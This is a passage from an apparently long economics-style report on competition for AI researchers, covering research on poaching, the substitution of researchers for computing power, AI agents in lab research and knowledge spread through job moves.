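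Even if the number of researchers stayed fixed, bidding could still speed up the field by moving them to places where they achieve more. The labs with the largest research budgets gain the most from a researcher's skill, so they can outbid the rest. A researcher who moves from a small lab to a large one may be able to test ideas that their old employer couldn't afford to try.

However, the highest bidder for a researcher may be a company that won't use the researcher's ideas. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) sets out a model in which an established firm hires an inventor and then shelves the inventor's idea. Suppose the firm earns $100 million from its current product. The idea would raise that to $120 million but cost $50 million to implement, so the firm wouldn't use it. A start-up could use the idea to take over the market and make $70 million.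 Because the established firm would then lose its $100 million, it can outbid the start-up for the inventor, and the better product never appears. This strategy works best when inventors are scarce, because the start-up can't easily find another one.

To test this, Akcigit and Goldschlag linked US patents to employment records for about 760,000 inventors. They defined established firms as those at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and young firms as those under six years old. They then paired inventors who joined established firms between 2005 and 2012 with similar inventors who joined young ones. Each pair worked in the same sector, started in the same quarter, and had similar ages and similar patent output or earnings over the previous four years. After the move, inventors at established firms differed from their counterparts as follows:

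| Measure | Difference at established firms |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Patent applications | About 6% fewer |
| Citations to their patents | 11.9% fewer |
| Share of citations that go to the employer's own patents | 37.7% higher |

The last row suggests that these inventors worked more on extending their employer's existing technology and less on anything new. Promotion into management doesn't explain the pattern, because inventors at young firms were more likely to be managers. But the authors don't claim that the new employer caused the difference. Inventors who expect to produce less may prefer a large, secure company, and the data can't show whether anyone shelved an idea. The average gap is also modest. Most inventors at established firms evidently kept working, so the result is far from the model's extreme case.

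If the result carried over to AI, its effect on the field's pace would depend on whether people moved to young firms or established ones. Google, Microsoft and Meta are established firms by the study's definition, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, still counts as young. John Jumper's move from Google to Anthropic would therefore tend to raise output, and Andrew Tulloch's move from Thinking Machines Lab to Meta would tend to lower it. Akcigit and Goldschlag note that large young firms, a group that now includes Anthropic, produce the patents with the greatest impact.

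Patents are a poor measure of AI research, however. A company must disclose its method to obtain one, and frontier labs prefer to keep their best training methods secret. Patent counts also don't measure how widely a company uses an idea. A small improvement to Google's Gemini may reach hundreds of millions of people, while a more original one at a start-up may reach nobody. Most inventors in the study worked in fields where output depends less on large amounts of computing power, so moving to a richer employer probably helped them less than it would help an AI researcher.

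*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI workers directly, though over an earlier period, 2010 to 2022. It uses online career records to follow moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%. Part of the rise may reflect more companies starting to hire AI workers. If many companies make their first one or two AI hires, the top 10% includes more companies, so its share can grow even when the leaders hire no faster.

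Past hiring also helped companies hire more. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect slightly more than twice as many new ones, and in Southeast Asia about 2.4 times as many. Yet the leading companies changed more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how many workers they attracted from other well-connected companies. In the US ranking for AI workers, 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the ranking for other workers.

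Companies that rose sharply in this ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that had not, but the evidence that they earned higher profits was inconclusive. Investors may have valued what the recruits could do, or investors and recruits may both have noticed that the company had good prospects. Neither result shows whether the workers did better research after they moved, so the study doesn't establish whether concentration speeds up the field.

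The study by Li and colleagues also covers a different market from the one frontier labs now compete in. They identified AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions, so their sample includes many people who apply AI at banks and retailers. They included only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing, and their data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

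## How much does AI progress depend on researchers rather than computing power?

Competition for researchers can change the pace of AI development only to the extent that the number and skill of researchers limit it. Researchers come up with ideas, and labs need computing power to test them. One more researcher adds little to a lab that already has more promising ideas than it can test, but a better researcher could add a great deal to a lab that is using its chips on poor experiments.

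### How researchers and computing power combine

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the lab's research output, K is its computing power for research, and L is its research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of computing power relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so increasing one soon adds little output unless the other also increases. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

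Suppose a lab expands its research staff tenfold but gets no more computing power. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so γ is 0.5. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its old level. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3 times its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 15% more researchers | With ten times as many | With an unlimited number |
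|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | +7% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | +7% | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | +7% | 4.3 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of supply is 0.25, employers who double their combined payroll get only 15% more research labour. An increase that small has about the same effect on progress whether the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power (σ) is 0.5 or 2. The effect depends much more on the weight on labour.

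A lab's spending gives a rough idea of how much its output depends on researchers rather than computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a lab keeps its costs as low as possible, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab uses 1% more of that input. In the first half of 2026, staff made up about 35% of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and research computing. At that share, 15% more researchers would raise output by about 5%. The staff figure includes people who do no research but leaves out restricted stock units. It may also overstate what researchers contribute, since labs pay partly to keep people away from competitors.

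The elasticity matters for bigger changes, and it depends on how well researchers can judge an idea without testing it at scale. Extra thought can replace computing power if researchers can rule out bad ideas by thinking or learn enough from small tests, but not if good ideas look just like bad ones until someone runs a large test. Cunningham (2025) makes this argument about AI systems that generate ideas in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, but it applies equally to people.

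### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each observation covered one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they looked at how much more of it the labs used per employee in response.

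The paper's baseline specification uses computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. An alternative specification replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, meaning tests close in size to its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress without more experiments.

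The answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If a unit of computing power halves in price but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-scale test costs five times more. The labs spent a growing share of their money on computing power. In the baseline specification, they were shifting spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. In the frontier-experiments specification, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

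It isn't clear which specification is right. The baseline has better data behind it, but adding the size of the labs' training runs to the calculation changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if the baseline is correct. The frontier-experiments version uses a very coarse assumption about research computing power, which labs don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training computing power for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

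The baseline result of 2.58 also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. A value of 0.89 would make the two inputs weak complements.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, still called the evidence on this question inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which labs randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

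Forecasters have to assume how easily labour can substitute for computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. This sets the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs at 1. With computing power fixed, ten times the labour would give about 3.5 times the progress.

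### Where the computing power goes

The labs' budgets show that they consider testing very important. Epoch AI compared spending on the final training runs of released models with all spending on computing power for research and development:

| Company and period | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
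| MiniMax, last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for computing power to test ideas, and for generating training data and training models that the companies never released. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs and took OpenAI's total from documents that investors received in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

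If a lab spends most of its research computing power on experiments rather than the final training run, a new researcher can't do much without a share of it. Researchers who ask about computing power before accepting a job are therefore also asking how productive they will be. But heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that they are irreplaceable. A lab might run many experiments because they are cheaper than hiring people who could predict the results.

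Computing power is growing quickly. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But the field as a whole can't train researchers nearly as fast as it builds data centres, so researchers become scarcer relative to computing power each year. If the two are complements, this alone would push researchers' pay up sharply, and the shortage of researchers would limit the field's pace more than it did before.

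Talent alone probably can't make up for a large shortage of computing power. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho argues that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power is unlikely to match them at the frontier, however good its researchers are. Ho notes that modern language models based on the transformer, the study of how models improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. But those companies could also afford the best researchers, so their record doesn't separate the effects of talent and computing power. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the computing power used for OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible.

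### Better methods and larger training runs

Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that give the same capability for less computing power. If it accounts for most of the improvement in AI models, researchers might seem to matter more than chips. Estimates of its speed vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the computing power needed for a given result in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell to a third each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth each year. In February 2026, Ho estimated that it fell to a tenth each year for the whole training process.

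On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed the number was higher.

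Kaplan also compared models' pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
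| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3, but they scored higher overall. Those two models had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A new training method thus raised capability more than better pretraining did. But reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so the improvement did not come entirely from researchers' ideas.

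Algorithmic progress also doesn't measure what researchers contribute by themselves, because they need computing power to find out which methods work. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in the same post. Some methods also help mainly at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10% of the computing power in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A lab that stopped building larger models would get less from such discoveries, although Davidson expects the effect to be small.

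We can use these estimates to calculate roughly how much higher spending on researchers could speed up the field. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, which implies that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. If employers doubled their combined payroll and got 15% more researchers, research output would rise by about 5%, and algorithms would end up about 5% more efficient than otherwise. If efficiency triples each year, that would put algorithms a little over two weeks ahead. With an elasticity of supply of 1, doubling the payroll would get employers 41% more researchers and put algorithms about six weeks ahead.

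The calculation assumes all researchers are equal and leaves out gains from moving people to labs where they achieve more. It still suggests that talent competition can't speed up the field much just by drawing in more people, at least at first.

### When extra researchers find the same ideas

Extra researchers may add even less than this if they repeat one another's work. Economic models often include a "stepping-on-toes" parameter to account for this. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, doubling research effort can produce less than twice the rate of progress.

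*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains how such repetition could arise by comparing ideas to apples on a tree. Researchers search at random, so the more apples others have already picked, the harder it is to find a new one. If one year of a researcher's work finds half of the remaining ideas, a second year finds half of the rest, or a quarter of the original total, and a third year finds an eighth.

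The value of adding another researcher of the same ability therefore falls quickly as the number of researchers grows. Epoch AI questions the assumptions behind this result, since colleagues can divide up the work and people with different backgrounds try different ideas. A lab can reduce repeated work by coordinating its staff, but competing labs that keep their results secret can't coordinate with one another in this way.

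Researchers who can reach higher apples keep their value, because no number of people with a shorter reach can replace them, which is also one of the conditions for the superstar effect. Cunningham and Shetty use the same idea to compare people with AI agents, which are cheaper but in their model can reach only the lower part of the tree:

ideas remaining = h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

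Here h is the share of ideas that agents can find, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The variables x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds new ideas per dollar. The first term counts ideas that both can find, and the second counts ideas that only people can find.

Suppose agents can reach half of the ideas and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people, with discovery rates of r_A = 1 for agents and r_H = 0.1 for people per million dollars. A lab should then spend its first $2.2 million on agents, which would find about 89% of the ideas within their reach. After that, it should spend every further dollar on people until a better agent arrives. Cheap agents therefore reduce the need for people at first, but the lab still needs people who can find the remaining ideas.

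Examples from early 2026 fit this pattern. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. It found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11%, though Karpathy said the changes weren't groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model faster, two AI-assisted entries saved around 1% each, while Muon, a method that people devised, saved 21%. These examples predate the models that frontier labs were using by the autumn.

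### How AI that does research changes the demand for people

AI systems now do much of the research at AI labs. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

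METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how AI affects the pace of development at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

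Greenblatt's formula implies that 12 times the labour, with computing power unchanged, would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which explains some of the difference between 12 and 1.9. Part of the remaining gap between 3.9 and 1.9 arises because staff compared themselves with people who had no AI, while the 1.9 comes from comparing two periods in which staff had it. Staff may also overestimate their gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of model users gave little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

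METR may also have overstated AI's contribution. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will buy more research computing power to match. Counting that growth in computing power separately reduces AI's share to below half. If this is right, researchers and their AI assistants would not have achieved the same acceleration without the additional computing power.

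In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress, but outsiders can't check that conclusion. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative.

One view is that AI will replace routine work and make human judgement more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week coding and running experiments and one day deciding what to try. If AI agents take over the coding and experiments, the researcher can make five times as many decisions, so a lab should pay more for someone who decides well. But if the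 lab lacks the computing power to run five times as many experiments, it needs fewer people to make those decisions. Pay for the best researchers could then rise while ordinary researchers lose their jobs.

Recent events give this view some support. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic also kept hiring rapidly as its models improved. Efforts to automate research create demand for researchers too. Axios notes that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement.

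The opposing view is that AI will learn to make these decisions too, ending the shortage. Anthropic has compared Claude with its own researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The comparison covered individual decisions, and choosing a two-year research programme may be harder. But the result suggests that AI could eventually develop this kind of judgement.

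To model AI systems that can do research, Whitfill and Wu add the number of AI researchers to the number of human ones. Infobae reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. If each agent were as good as a human researcher, hiring ten more people would increase the research labour of a lab with 1,000 people and 30,000 agents by only 0.03%. No lab would pay someone $30 million a year for work that an agent could do for $1 million. Computing power would then limit the pace of progress, and labs would compete for chips and electricity instead of people.

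Progress might accelerate without more people or chips if each model improved research enough to produce a larger improvement in the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain while its models improved by 16 points, or about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they wrote before METR published the higher productivity figures.

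How soon AI can do researchers' work matters to labs deciding what to pay them. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Meta's four-year pay packages from 2025 run until 2029. If those timelines hold, the researchers who accepted Meta's packages will still be receiving shares after AI can do much of their work.

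## Do researchers who change employers speed up the whole field?

When a researcher joins a competitor, their former colleagues still know most of what the researcher knows. The move therefore copies knowledge, and AI development could speed up even if the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same.

Whether a researcher's move speeds up the whole field depends largely on which lab gains. Suppose one lab is twelve months behind the leader. If a recruit from the leader saves it six months of work, that lab speeds up, but the best AI system in the world is no better than it would have been. Now suppose two labs are level, and each has a secret method that cuts training costs by 20%. If each hires someone who knows the other's method, and the methods work together, both labs' costs fall by a further 20% and the best AI systems improve faster.

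### What a recruit brings

A training recipe includes the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and many small technical tricks. The people who developed it also remember which alternatives failed. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and haven't written down for outsiders. A competitor can learn a little about a recipe by studying the finished model, but can't learn which alternatives failed.

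Suppose a lab has eight candidate methods, only one of which works, and each takes a month and $10 million to test. If the lab tests them in random order, it will need 4.5 tests on average to find the one that works. A recruit who remembers that five of the eight failed elsewhere cuts the average to two tests, which saves $25 million and two and a half months.

*从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr carried by Wallstreetcn, puts the computing cost of one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million). A headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining project.

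Employers don't always use what a recruit knows. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes research by Pham and colleagues on companies whose working methods depend closely on one another. Staff at such companies may be reluctant to change one method just because a newcomer did it differently.

### The evidence from patents

Most research on learning by hiring uses patents. An inventor whose name appears on patents from two companies has probably changed jobs, and a patent that cites an earlier one probably uses its idea.

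Almeida and Kogut (1999) compared regions and found that knowledge stayed more local where more people changed employers within the region. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from US companies to companies abroad. These engineers built on their former employers' ideas more often than their new colleagues did. But a company may hire an engineer because it already plans to work on the same subject, in which case it might have used the engineer's ideas even without the hire.

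Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tried to remove this bias. They measured how much more often the hiring company cited a recruit's old patents after the move, and compared that change with the change for similar patents by other inventors. The hiring companies had cited the recruits' patents unusually often even before the move. Afterwards the rate rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 citations a year for each patent, which was an increase of about 202% after adjusting for the trend in the comparison patents. The change is small in absolute terms. If a recruit had ten old patents, the new employer would cite them about one extra time every four years.

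Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work. Inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only a third, and the recruit's own role stayed large over time. Hiring thus gave companies continued use of the recruit's ideas more than it spread those ideas to other employees. This may matter less in AI, because a recruit can build a method into a model that the whole company then uses. Singh and Agrawal also note that fully establishing cause and effect would require something like randomly assigned job moves.

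To learn whether job changes help the field, researchers have to count the old employer's losses too. *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?* (Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde, 2015) did this for all Danish companies that carried out research between 1999 and 2004. When research staff moved, the old and new employers together produced more patents. The new employer gained most if the recruit came from a company that already patented. The old employer also gained if the person left for another company that patented, presumably because former colleagues stayed in touch. According to an earlier version of the study, this benefit outweighed the disruption and lost knowledge. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* offers similar evidence from the American semiconductor industry, where companies that lost staff became more likely to cite the patents of the companies those employees joined.

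Most studies identify job changes from patents, so they miss everyone who stops patenting after a move. The Danish data avoid this problem, as Written Description (2015), a blog on patent research, points out. Since a patent has to describe something new, the Danish result also reflects more than companies catching up. But it may not apply to frontier labs, which keep their best methods secret and have more reason than most Danish companies to stop former colleagues from talking.

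### How reasoning models spread

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, which works through many steps before it answers. Competitors matched it quickly. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months* describes its performance as comparable to o1's. Within days Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published its report on *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The model scored 96.2 on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500 and, according to Moonshot, matched o1 at reasoning.

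OpenAI's announcement alone probably helped competitors, because it showed them that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once someone had shown it was possible. It also cites RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein structures. A small academic team built it within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, without hiring anyone from DeepMind. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not the details, which DeepMind published only on the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

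Epoch AI has also heard informally that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If so, hiring is an unlikely explanation, since a researcher could hardly have left OpenAI, joined Anthropic and rebuilt the method in that time. Anthropic may already have been working on something similar.

From January 2025, other labs could read how two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, trained models with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* summarises both recipes. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone could teach a pretrained model to check its own answers, although the model sometimes mixed languages. It largely fixed this by first training the model on a small number of long worked examples. Moonshot also began with long examples.

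DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled them, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He gave no details (Fortune, 2025), and DeepSeek later denied the charge. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the machine-learning engineer Lewis Tunstall says that nobody can be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggest DeepSeek's method didn't need OpenAI's outputs.

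Distillation clearly can transfer ability. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's examples to train smaller models, with these results on MATH and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% |

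None of these accounts traces R1 or Kimi k1.5 to a former OpenAI employee, and most of the DeepSeek authors in the Hoover Institution study had never worked outside China. Staff who had worked abroad, or who had friends at American labs, could still have passed on useful details. But the main idea spread within months through OpenAI's announcement and open publication, so a ban on changing jobs would probably have delayed it very little.

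### Moves to and among Chinese companies

People may matter more for the parts of a recipe that nobody publishes. Since 2025 several senior researchers have left American labs for Chinese companies, and others have moved between Chinese companies or come from elsewhere in Asia. VietTimes, which draws mainly on the Chinese press, describes these cases:

| Researcher | From | To | New role |
|---|---|---|---|
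| Yonghui Wu | Google DeepMind | ByteDance, February 2025 | Head of its Seed research division |
| Shunyu Yao | OpenAI | Tencent, December 2025 | Chief AI scientist, later head of all foundation models |
| Yonglong Tian | OpenAI | Tencent, mid-2026 | Head of multimodal research |
| Tianyu Pang | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | Tencent, February 2026 | Principal researcher, reportedly left within nine months |
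| Fuli Luo | DeepSeek | Xiaomi, November 2025 | Head of its MiMo model team |
| Daya Guo | DeepSeek | ByteDance, April 2026 | Head of a team that builds AI agents |

36Kr goes further and credits gains to individual recruits. Chang Zhou, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for at least 10 million yuan a year. According to 36Kr, ByteDance then quickly made a breakthrough in multimodal models that became the basis of Seedance, its popular video generator. Yean Cheng, a core contributor to the GLM-4.5 models at Z.ai (also called Zhipu), moved to Moonshot in 2026. An industry source told 36Kr that Cheng worked mainly on training Moonshot's K3 model to write code as an agent, which had been one of Z.ai's strengths.

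The job changes are fairly easy to confirm. Cheng's name, for example, is on the K3 report. But the evidence for what the recruits contributed is anecdotal. ByteDance hired many other people over the same period and might have improved its video models without Zhou. 36Kr's sources are mostly unnamed, and the headhunters among them earn money by convincing companies that one person can make a great difference.

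36Kr compares the spread of a recipe to a star chef changing restaurants. No restaurant stays ahead for long, but the city gets more good restaurants, and 36Kr says this raises the ceiling for the whole industry. The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that more restaurants become good. Diners benefit when a second restaurant serves the chef's old dish, but the best dish in the city is the same as before unless someone improves on it.

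### Catching up and moving ahead

Epoch AI doubts that companies with little computing power could catch up with the leaders through the knowledge that recruits bring. Even a lab that learned a competitor's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

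Knowledge also flows from poorer labs to richer ones. Frontier labs read the academic literature, can study open-weight models, and can offer researchers more money. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. If both sides gain equally from what they learn, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. As a rough guide to the size of knowledge spillovers, Epoch AI cites a finding that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other companies in related technologies raise their research spending by 10%, though it admits that this isn't directly comparable with computing power. Distillation helps the follower more, but Epoch AI guesses that even this only narrows the gap several-fold.

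As of April 2026, the gap between Chinese models and the frontier had stayed roughly constant on Epoch AI's combined measure of capability. If the researchers recruited in 2025 had brought very large gains, the gap should have begun to shrink, though many of the senior researchers moved too late to affect those figures.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides a broader test, using the benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much computing power, shared methods and advantages specific to one developer each contributed to performance. Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. Developers' own know-how mattered much more in smaller models, where some companies needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result.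 The computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold over the period.

On these figures, a recruit's knowledge should help a company catch up far more than it helps the leader move ahead. But Mertens and colleagues probably understate the role of methods at today's frontier. Their top model is GPT-4.5, yet in Kaplan's comparison OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored higher on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite weaker pretraining. They also calculate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which leaves out much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. And a developer's advantage may lie in its data or software, which a departing researcher can't take along.

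Moves between leading labs are therefore the most likely to speed up the frontier. Most of the people who left DeepMind in the year to summer 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and some of them must have known methods that their new colleagues did not. The size of the speedup depends on how much the labs' methods still differ. The labs have hired from one another for years, so they may have few large secrets left to exchange. No published study measures the effect.

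### What turnover costs

A researcher's departure can slow the old employer beyond the loss of that person's own work. Axios reports that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the remaining staff, and that labs may pay repeatedly to recruit or keep the same few people. Start-ups are especially vulnerable. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year.

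Large labs can be thinly staffed too. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, describes a lab of 500 people with about 300 research projects. That is fewer than two people per project, although many people presumably work on several. Losing one person could therefore stop a small project.

The new employer loses time as well. If a researcher needs three months to learn a lab's software and data, that is a third of a nine-month stay and about 6% of a four-year one.

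Nearly 70 core technical staff left ByteDance's Seed division in 2025. An employee told 36Kr that ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. But if both teams work on the same problem, the field gets less new research from the same number of people. Some companies may also poach researchers to slow a competitor down. A person at another large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company had picked out a rival's ten most important researchers and tried to hire each one. If they refused, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors, since either outcome would weaken the rival.

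Labs may respond to leaks by telling fewer of their staff about important results. 36Kr reports that some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so restricting access only after someone resigns may be too late. Earlier restrictions mean that researchers who leave know less, but those who stay may repeat experiments their colleagues have already run.

Leaks also reduce the reward for making a discovery. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million and would earn the lab $150 million, spread evenly over a year, if no competitor had the result. If a competitor's new recruit brings the result over after four months and the income then stops, the lab earns only $50 million and would do better not to run the experiment. Epoch AI similarly argues that if copying removed the need for costly experiments, frontier labs would have less reason to do research at all. So far they haven't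 cut back. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing power in 2026, even though competitors had matched o1 within months. A short lead may earn enough to pay for the research, particularly if a lab expects to make its next discovery before others have copied the last one.

### Trade secret lawsuits

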